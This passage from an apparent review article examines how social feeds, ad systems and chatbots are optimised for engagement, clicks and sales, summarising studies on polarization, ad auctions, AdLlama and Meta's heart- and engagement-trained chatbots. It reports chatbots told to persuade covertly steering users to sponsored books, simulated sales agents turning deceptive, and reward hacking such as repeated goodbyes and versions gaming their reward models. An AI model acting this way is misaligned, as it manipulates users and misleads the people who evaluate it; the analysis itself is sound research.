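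The audit covers the first ten tweets shown on one occasion to a group that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. It also predates X's current models and weights. Its main result still casts doubt on revealed preference, the idea that people's behaviour shows what they want, because the people whose behaviour trained the ranking also gave answers that conflicted with it.

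### Experiments on political attitudes

Someone who feels worse about a rival party straight after reading a nasty tweet may not feel that way for long. To look for lasting changes in attitude, researchers have altered people's feeds for days or months and then surveyed them. They often measure affective polarization, which means dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement with their policies. A common tool is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

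The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the normal ranking to a feed with the newest posts first, and followed them for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It also changed what they saw, but did not significantly change their political knowledge or their polarization, on issues or towards the other party.

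A companion experiment kept the ranking but changed the mix of sources. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports that cutting posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, for 23,377 users, had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. In a third experiment, removing reshared posts lowered news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations but did not change polarization. None of the three experiments changed affective polarization on Facebook by as much as 0.03 standard deviations.

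Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, studied a much narrower target without the platform's help. *Science* published the work in 2025. A language model scored every political post in a participant's X feed for eight attitudes, among them hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. A browser extension then moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added extra hostile posts for another, about eleven a day on average. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and were matched to the reader's own politics.

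The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Their feeds were altered for the last seven days. Those who saw less hostility warmed to the other party by 2.11 degrees compared with their control group, and those who saw more cooled by 2.48 degrees. The margins of error are wide (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result), but the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, as expected if the posts were the cause. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with about three years of the national trend. In surveys placed inside the feed, participants also reported changes in anger and sadness, which had faded by the final questionnaire. Three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

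Engagement didn't change measurably in either group. Demoting hostile posts may therefore have little effect on a platform's engagement, although a study of this size could easily miss a drop that a company would care about.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Most of the rankings promoted posts likely to build bridges between the parties or added reliable news. Taken together, the rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

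### Switching X's algorithm on

All of these experiments began with people who were already using an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could also test switching people to an algorithmic feed, because about a quarter of its participants had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment began. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished.

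Among the 1,206 users who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made their views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. A quarter of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with a fifth of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% held a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33%. Party loyalty and affective polarization didn't change. People used X more but reported no change in life satisfaction.

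For the larger group who had started on the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these attitudes significantly.

The feed's contents may explain this. About 17% of the posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 15% in the chronological one. Posts by political activists were also more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organisations made up 11% of it, compared with 27% of the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that, by the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off at that point would have left much of its influence in place, because users would still have been following the new accounts.

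This plausibly explains why the Meta experiments found so little, since their participants had used an algorithmic feed for years before the experiments removed it. But the X experiment doesn't prove it, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from those who never changed the default, in ways that age or education don't capture. The direction of the shift is specific to X in 2023. The change seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and a feed that promoted other material might affect different people, or nobody.

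Twitter's 2023 ranking formula had no term for changing users' opinions of Ukraine. If the formula roughly describes how the feed worked, seven weeks of ranking for engagement shifted political views as a side effect.

### Recommended videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the common belief that YouTube leads viewers towards ever more extreme videos. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people watched real videos on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage, on a site the researchers had built to resemble YouTube. The researchers altered YouTube's actual recommendations so that some viewers got a balanced choice and others a slanted one. Slanted recommendations influenced what people watched, but even heavy slanting had no consistent effect on their opinions about policy.

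The experiments are good evidence that a run of slanted recommendations does not quickly radicalise an ordinary viewer. But a viewing session is a short time to change somebody's mind about gun control, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a year of such recommendations.

### Why the results differ

Length of exposure can't fully explain why the results differ, because Piccardi's group found a change after seven days and Guess's group found none after three months.

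Which posts an experiment moves seems to matter more than how long it runs. Switching to a chronological feed reorders everything at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones. Piccardi and colleagues moved only posts that they had reason to think would polarise people, and reduced exposure to them by 91%. If those posts cause the harm, an experiment that barely changes exposure to them will find little effect, however long it runs. The null results therefore don't show that engagement ranking is harmless in general. They compare it only with particular alternatives, such as a chronological feed, which has faults of its own.

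Whether a study finds a change also depends on what it asks about. On X, views about current events shifted while feelings about the parties did not. Someone who has voted Republican for thirty years is unlikely to switch parties after a summer on X, but may well have no settled opinion about a new prosecution or a foreign leader.

Some of the disagreement is about precision. The 2020 Facebook experiments could only detect changes in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, so a change as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would probably have been reported as no effect. A change that small could still matter. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. If the scales are comparable, the experiments could miss an effect as large as a year of the national trend.

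These experiments also have a limit that a larger sample cannot fix, because they change individual users' feeds while the people who write the posts carry on as before. When Facebook began to reward comments and reshares, some publishers turned to outrage in response. A user who then switched to a chronological feed would still have seen posts from those publishers, and so would everybody in the comparison group, so comparing the two groups would miss the change in what people write. It would also miss whatever users pick up from friends and relatives whose feeds stayed the same. Economists call these general equilibrium effects, and they could be much larger than anything the experiments measured.

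The effects of feeds on polarization could also be small. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarization grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the Americans least likely to use the internet. Affective polarization also hasn't risen consistently in other rich countries, which use much the same platforms. Both findings are evidence against feeds being the main cause of the long American trend, though the US data end well before today's recommendation systems.

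A better test would change the ranking for a whole city or country and compare it with similar places for long enough for publishers and politicians to adapt. Only the platforms could run it. Their ordinary A/B tests also miss this adaptation, because people in both test groups read the same authors.

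## How are advertising and shopping systems optimised for purchases?

Social media companies hold people's attention to sell it to advertisers, but most advertisers want people to take a specific action. A shoe shop wants people to buy shoes, and a games studio wants people to install its game. Advertising platforms therefore let advertisers choose the action they want, then look for the people most likely to take it.

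Advertisers on Meta choose an "optimization goal" and set a bid for it, according to *Bidding overview*, a page for developers that the company updated in June 2026. To promote an app, an advertiser can aim to pay about $10 for every 1,000 people who see the advert, or about $10 for every person who installs the app. Meta charges for showing the advert in both cases, but if the goal is installs, Facebook shows it to people who are more likely to install the app.

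The other goals include clicks, conversations with the business, purchases on the advertiser's own site and the revenue from them. For brand-awareness campaigns, the default goal is "ad recall lift", an estimate of how many more people would remember the advert. Advertisers can therefore already pay a platform to optimise for an effect on people's minds, although remembering an advert is a small effect.

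### The auction

Whenever there is space for an advert, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Instagram explains to its users that the winner is the advert with the highest "total value", which depends on three things: the bid, the estimated chance that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, and a quality score. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the arithmetic as

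$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality}$$

Suppose that a bookshop and a games studio compete to reach the same person. With invented numbers, the auction might look like this:

| | Action wanted | Bid per action | Chance of the action | Bid × chance | Quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | Sale | $20 | 0.2% | $0.04 | +$0.01 | $0.05 |
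| Games studio | Install | $3 | 2% | $0.06 | −$0.02 | $0.04 |

The multiplication converts each bid into the expected value of showing the advert once, so an advertiser that wants a rare sale can compete with one that wants a common install. The studio would win on expected value alone, but it loses because of its quality score, which falls when people hide an advert or when the advert uses sensational language. If the next user is twice as likely to install games, the studio's total rises to $0.10 and it wins.

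The advertiser buys an outcome, and the platform finds the people who will produce it. Neither needs to know why those people respond. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) describes how advertisers on Facebook bid on the objective itself, and argues that the delivery system can then skew who sees an advert, so the audience may differ from the one the advertiser had in mind.

### Predicting a sale and causing one

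The estimated action rate is a prediction of what a user will do after seeing the advert. It doesn't show what the user would have done without the advert, which matters because many of the people most likely to buy something would have bought it anyway.

Suppose it costs $500 to show a shoe advert to either of two groups of 10,000 people. In group 1, which might consist of people who already have the shoes in their online basket, 10% buy them without seeing the advert and 10.5% buy them if they see it. In group 2, 1% buy them without seeing the advert and 2% buy them if they see it.

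| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the advert | 1,000 | 100 |
| Purchases with the advert | 1,050 | 200 |
| Purchases the advert caused | 50 | 100 |
| Cost per purchase with the advert | $0.48 | $2.50 |
| Cost per purchase the advert caused | $10 | $5 |

A model that predicts purchases would choose group 1, and a report that counted every sale after an advert would make this look like an excellent choice. But the same money spent on group 2 would cause twice as many purchases. An uplift model would find group 2, because it ranks people by the difference the advert makes:

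$$\text{uplift}(x) = P(\text{buy} \mid x, \text{advert}) - P(\text{buy} \mid x, \text{no advert})$$

Here $x$ is what the company knows about a person. One simple method is to withhold the advert from a random group, then train one model to predict purchases by people who could see it and another to predict purchases by people who could not. The company then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's.

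Estimating uplift requires much more data than predicting purchases because uplift is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. By the usual standards for planning an experiment (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), confirming the effect in group 2 would take about 2,300 people in each arm, while confirming it in group 1 would take about 58,000. This is one reason why companies have often optimised for predicted purchases instead. In 2025, however, Meta began to offer a setting that optimises delivery for sales its models predict the advert will cause.

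Switching to uplift saves advertisers money, but it also makes influence the target. A purchase predictor can do well by finding people who have already decided to buy, whereas an uplift model identifies people whose actions the advert can change. It counts someone who learns about a useful product the same as someone who gives in to a countdown timer.

### How much do adverts change?

eBay provided an early warning about the gap between prediction and effect. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) described what happened when the company stopped paying for search adverts in some places and kept them in others. When it dropped adverts on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary, free search results, since people who search for "eBay" are usually on their way to eBay. For other searches, a conventional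 analysis of sales and spending put the return on the adverts at more than 1,600%. The experiment put it at −63%. Some new and infrequent customers did buy more because of the adverts, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

A company advertising on Facebook can run a lift test, which randomly divides users into a group that can see a campaign and a group that cannot. As Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, users in both groups go through the same auction. If the campaign wins the auction for someone in the control group, the system removes its advert just before display and shows the runner-up. The comparison therefore measures the campaign's effect on the kind of people Meta's algorithm selected.

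Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 of these experiments to find out whether an advertiser could get the same answer without a control group. The usual approach is to compare people who saw a campaign with people who happened not to see it, and to adjust for the differences between them. The researchers had more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely they were to respond. They tried two statistical methods, an older one that matches people who were equally likely to see the advert and a newer one called double machine learning. This table shows the median increase that each approach attributed to the adverts:

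| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket or similar | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the better method gave a median increase of 24%, nearly five times the true figure of 5%. If the people who saw a campaign made 105 purchases, a 5% increase would mean that the campaign caused five of them, but an advertiser who believed the 24% figure would credit it with about 20. Both methods were more accurate for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who, like group 1 in the example above, had already dealt with the advertiser.

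Gordon and his co-authors attribute the errors more to missing data than to the statistical methods. The delivery system chooses who sees an advert using details of each auction that platforms don't usually keep, so an analyst cannot fully reconstruct why one user saw it and another didn't. One of the three authors worked at Meta, but a company that sells advertising has little to gain from the finding that common methods exaggerate the effects of adverts.

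The platforms are good at finding likely buyers, but for the median campaign in this sample, about 95% of the purchases by people who saw the ads would have happened anyway. A 5% rise in sales can still be very profitable, and some campaigns did much better than the median.

### Adverts matched to personality

Tailoring the message to the person might have a bigger effect. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. Facebook didn't let advertisers target personality directly, so the researchers targeted people who had "liked" pages that were especially popular with extraverts or introverts. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million women with adverts written for one group or the other. The advert for extraverts told women to dance as if nobody was watching, while the one for introverts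 said that beauty didn't have to shout. Across three experiments, adverts that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than adverts that did not. Very few people bought anything in either case, and the beauty campaign led to about 390 purchases.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in the same journal in 2018 that the experiments had not randomly assigned people to adverts. Within each audience, Facebook's delivery algorithm determined who saw which advert. If it had shown the matching advert to women who bought more cosmetics anyway, sales would have risen even if the wording made no difference. Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The algorithm was optimised to find responsive people for all of the adverts, so it would have had to do this better for the matching ones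 in several campaigns. The original data cannot rule out that coincidence. Adjusting for age and a few other traits wouldn't settle the matter either, since Gordon and his co-authors achieved little by adjusting for 5,000.

Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta, have since measured how common this problem is in 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms in the spring of 2025. In these tests, the algorithm still chooses who sees each version of a campaign within the group assigned to it. The audiences often differed, with 22% of the comparisons of user characteristics showing a gap of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The figure was 0.16% in lift tests, where the control group goes through the same selection.

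They also found that advertisers can reduce the problem by giving both versions the same goals, budgets, bids, target audiences and placements. Only three tests in the sample met their strictest conditions. Another 17, from a search over two years, showed no sign of imbalance either. Burtch and colleagues don't consider different audiences a flaw, because advertisers want to know how a campaign will perform when the algorithm chooses who sees it. But most of these tests can't show researchers whether the words persuaded anyone.

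Matching adverts to personality may well work, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A delivery algorithm can do much of this matching without a theory of personality. If one version of an advert gets more clicks from a certain kind of user, the algorithm will show it to more users of that kind, even if nobody at the company could describe what they have in common.

### Training a model to write adverts

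Until recently, advertising systems were optimised only to choose among adverts that people had written. Meta already had a tool that suggested variations on an advertiser's text, but its first versions imitated examples that people or a larger model had written following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a new version, AdLlama, to write text that people click on.

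They began with old adverts for which advertisers had tried several texts while keeping the picture, title and audience the same. This gave them about 7 million pairs of texts, each with a winner and a loser by click-through rate (the share of showings that lead to a click). They trained a reward model to give the winner the higher score. On pairs it had not seen before, the model picked the winner about 57% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. The language model then learned by reinforcement learning to maximise

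$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL} - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

where $x$ is the advertiser's text, $y$ the new version and $r$ the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the imitation model it started as, and the last term discourages long adverts, which it had a tendency to write. The weights $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two penalties.

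Even with these penalties, Jiang and colleagues ran into reward hacking. As training went on, the score kept rising but the adverts became repetitive or irrelevant. They checked the model against a second reward model trained on different data, asked people to judge a small sample of adverts, and then chose a version from before the quality fell.

The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers and about 640,000 advert variations. Advertisers who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those with the imitation model, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a range of about 0.7% to 13% for this increase, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

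Better wording may not account for all of the extra clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from when it favoured the best performers. Jiang and colleagues, who all worked for Meta at the time, acknowledge that the real goal is usually purchases, and that clicks serve as a proxy because purchases are too rare to give a clear training signal. They don't report whether the extra clicks led to any purchases.

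The method needs only text and a number that measures how people respond to it. Jiang and colleagues suggest using it for product descriptions and customer service, as well as teaching materials and public campaigns on subjects such as vaccination. AdLlama started from a small model that Meta released in 2023. Training it with a reward model only modestly better than guessing was enough to measurably change how Facebook's users behaved.

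### Sales assistants

Unlike an advert, a shopping chatbot can ask what the customer wants and answer objections. Companies don't necessarily train these chatbots on sales. Alibaba, for example, has published tests of two that it trained mainly on judgements of their replies.

The first suggests questions a customer might ask next. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality Over Clicks* that a new assistant has too few users to train on clicks, and that clicks can also reward attractive but useless suggestions. They had another language model score each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it moved the conversation forward. They multiplied the three scores, so an appealing suggestion with a false premise would get a total score at or near zero. In a live test, the final system brought 6.24% more buyers, 8.47% more orders and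 12.81% more sales by value than an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't give margins of error for these gains. The earlier version also appears to have used the quality scores, so the test doesn't show that optimising for quality sells more than optimising for clicks.

The second is an artificial presenter that publicly answers viewers' questions on Taobao Live, Alibaba's live shopping service. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness*, the TaoLive AIGC LLM Team (2026) rewarded it for accurate, useful replies and sensible tool use, and counted false promises and unsupported product claims as errors. By contrast, sales agents trained only to sell have become deceptive in simulations.

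The team tested the new presenter against the old one on 1,976,770 visitors. Product page views per visitor rose by 0.91%. The company's testing software marked the result as significantly positive on one day, but the team reported no confidence interval or p-value, and more page views don't necessarily mean more purchases. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to the training alone.

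The presenter's design may matter more than this small gain. Its sales strategies are written in instructions outside the model, so staff can change them within hours without retraining it. A company could therefore train an assistant to be accurate and helpful, then give it a different commercial goal in its instructions.

### Chatbots that promote sponsored products

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of instructing a chatbot to push particular products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either an ordinary search page or one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

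| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

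The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The chat format made little difference, since the first two rows are statistically indistinguishable. The large difference came from instructing the models to persuade, though nobody had trained them to sell these books. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another. A warning and labels reduced the effect too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

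Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. These tactics predicted choices better than the chatbots' lavish praise for sponsored books did. The chatbots rarely made up information. These are correlations, because the chatbots chose their own tactics in each conversation, and some participants may have both prompted the chatbot to use a tactic more and been easier to persuade. Still, the results suggest that regulators who look for false claims could miss a chatbot that steers customers by describing the alternatives flatly.

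To test whether participants wanted the books they ended up with, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers interpret this as a sign of real conviction. When participants learned which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots. Salvi and colleagues call this drop modest, but it was roughly one in seven of those who had preferred the book to the dollar.

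The stakes were low because participants were not spending their own money, and the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books, so a random recommendation was unlikely to be terrible. Steering someone towards a particular mortgage might be harder and would do more damage. But real advertisers would promote products that suited the customer instead of choosing them at random, which could make persuasion more effective.

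### What ChatGPT and Amazon's assistant are for

OpenAI's stated policy is closer to the second row of that table than to the third. When it added shopping results to ChatGPT in April 2025, it said that the products were chosen independently and were not adverts. In January 2026 it announced a test of adverts for some American users. It promised that adverts would be separate from ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them. It also said that it optimised answers for what was most helpful to the user, and did not optimise for time spent using ChatGPT. Few of Salvi's participants noticed the covert persuasion, which suggests that users would struggle to tell if a company broke such promises.

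Trishul Chilimbi, an Amazon vice-president, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024 that the company trained its shopping assistant, Rufus, using reinforcement learning on customers' feedback about whether they liked its answers. Amazon has emphasised sales when describing Rufus to investors. In October 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that the assistant was on track to bring in more than $10 billion a year in additional sales.

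The 60% figure doesn't show that Rufus caused any purchases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24% of visitors who need something specific make a purchase, as do 4% of those who are only browsing, and that the assistant changes neither rate. If visitors who need something specific make up 60% of the people who use the assistant but only 30% of those who don't, then 16% of users and 10% of non-users will buy. Users would be 60% more likely to buy, even though the assistant caused none of the purchases. Crediting the assistant with that difference would be the same mistake as crediting an advert with purchases by people who were already going to buy.

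Jassy did not describe an experiment to support the claim that Rufus causes additional sales. Amazon could test it by withholding Rufus from a random group of shoppers for a few months and comparing their total spending with everyone else's. The comparison would have to include shoppers who never open Rufus, because those who choose to open it may already be more likely to buy.

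## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions?

Amazon can count the orders that follow a chat with its assistant, but most chatbot conversations don't end in an order. Developers who want to know whether a conversation went well have therefore looked at what users do during it and whether they come back.

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. Its developers tuned it for the average number of conversation turns per session, and Zhou, Gao and colleagues reported in 2020 that this average had reached 23. Chai Research runs an app for chatting with fictional characters. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model for the app on signs such as whether the user kept talking. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made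 conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%, without retraining the chatbot.

### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta did retrain the chatbot. Users of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, can press on a reply to leave a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. Hearts are more common in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and people often leave one as a friendly way to end the conversation.

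The engineers preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up corresponded to 5% higher odds. The comparison adjusts for how heavily people used the chatbot on their first day, but someone who likes the product is likely both to leave hearts and to come back. It therefore doesn't show that replies that earn more hearts cause people to return.

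The reward model learned from a million conversations. Hearts are rare, so the engineers added extra examples of them until a tenth of the conversations had one. Given a reply that earned a heart and one that didn't, the model scores the first higher about 85% of the time. The engineers also checked it against ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. The model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. But the model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the engineers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style.

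They then trained three versions of the chatbot, using two further reward models that had learned to score helpfulness and safety from expert annotators' judgements. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
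|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Predicted chance of a heart, compared with the first version | – | +18% | +33% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one, which is 280 more hearts per million replies. By the paper's calculation, the true increase is between 1% and 19% for the smaller weight and between 19% and 37% for the larger. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as a separate trial. Meta assigned people to versions, so a few users who leave hearts constantly could skew the result. With a stricter calculation, the range for the larger weight would probably still exclude zero, but the range for the smaller weight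 might not.

Helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users, and the percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. The gap between the scores is easier to interpret. In the statistical model behind them, a reply that scores 0.25 higher than another would win an annotator's preference with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.56$$

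So annotators would prefer the original chatbot's replies to those of the most heavily trained version about 56% of the time, which is a modest loss.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People in such conversations may well value warmth, so some of the gain is probably a real improvement for them. But both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user said their day was going badly, and the reward model scored a reply that ended with reassurance and a list of resources higher than one that ended by asking what was on their mind.

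The chatbot said "bye" more often because people leave hearts at the end of conversations. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the chatbot learned to write closing messages. It answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was typing gibberish. Training for longer conversations would have discouraged goodbyes, and some companion apps do respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking.

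Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and say such "friendliness hacks" limit how hard they can train for hearts. They could find this hack by searching for a word, but the change in tone was harder to study. They admit that reading samples and running a sentiment classifier could miss subtler changes. One fix they propose is to reward hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness.

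The reward model was still fairly accurate at the end of training. It predicted that users would give 33% more hearts, and they gave 28% more. But hearts were no longer a good measure of helpfulness, and predicting them more accurately wouldn't have fixed that.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Another group at Meta works on the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how they built 15 versions of the underlying model from early 2024 to the spring of 2025. They state their goal openly, which is to increase the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement:

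$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar Y_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

For each of the $n$ users in a test, $\bar Y_i$ is the share of days on which they engaged with a character. $S_i$ is their total engagement, apparently the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if they engaged at all and 0 if they didn't. Breadth therefore measures how regularly users engage, and depth measures how active they are if they engage at all.

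Depth can be misleading on its own. Suppose in one week five people send 20 messages each and five others send 2 each, for a depth of 11 messages per person. If a new version drives away the five light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 20 although nobody is writing more. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both.

Each round of development began with conversations from the current version. After filtering them for privacy and safety, the engineers showed a varied sample to trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. The engineers used these choices to train a reward model. They then trained the chatbot to imitate high-scoring replies and continued with reinforcement learning. Finally, they gave the new version to about 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who had the existing one.

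The main reward was thus how engaging the annotators judged a reply to be. The engineers also trained models to predict several of users' own reactions, including hearts. They ended up using only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and only to help select examples for the chatbot to imitate.

Nie and colleagues did not use reactions directly as a reward, for three reasons. People tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a system trained on thumbs-ups learns to write long answers instead of asking. People also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, much as Meta AI users did with hearts. Some kinds of conversation attract far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model can score well by recognising a romantic role-play without judging the quality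 of the reply.

Annotators' ratings also have weaknesses, because annotators often disagree about what is engaging. On pairs of replies where three annotators had agreed, the trained reward models picked the same reply 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 67% for untrained ones. On pairs judged by a single annotator, training made almost no difference. The trained models also lost accuracy quickly. On the next batch of live chats, about a month newer, they were right only 50% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Newer data helped the chatbot too. In one test, training it on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

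The first seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and the table shows the eight that followed. The last two columns give the "win rate", which is how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. One column covers prompts from users, and the other covers prompts from staff and contractors.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
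|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
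| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. In their detailed figures, seven versions improved on each measure, but only six improved on both, because version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) clearly improved both after allowing for margins of error.

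If every gain had lasted and built on the one before, people would have engaged on about a fifth more days by the end, and those who engaged would have done about 70% more. These figures are probably too high, because a week is short enough that novelty could account for part of each gain, and Nie and colleagues say that the growth in use over this period was not all due to the model.

Version 12 failed in a different way from the chatbot trained for hearts. The reward model scored it higher than any other version on users' prompts, but scored the old version higher on internal prompts. The live test, which measured what people actually did, showed that users engaged less deeply. Training had made the chatbot better at getting high scores in the sort of conversation the reward model was trained on, but not more engaging.

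The engineers responded with a rule that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They report that later versions kept to it and recovered, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and 11 points for version 14, may be a better warning sign, although a single failure is very little evidence for any rule.

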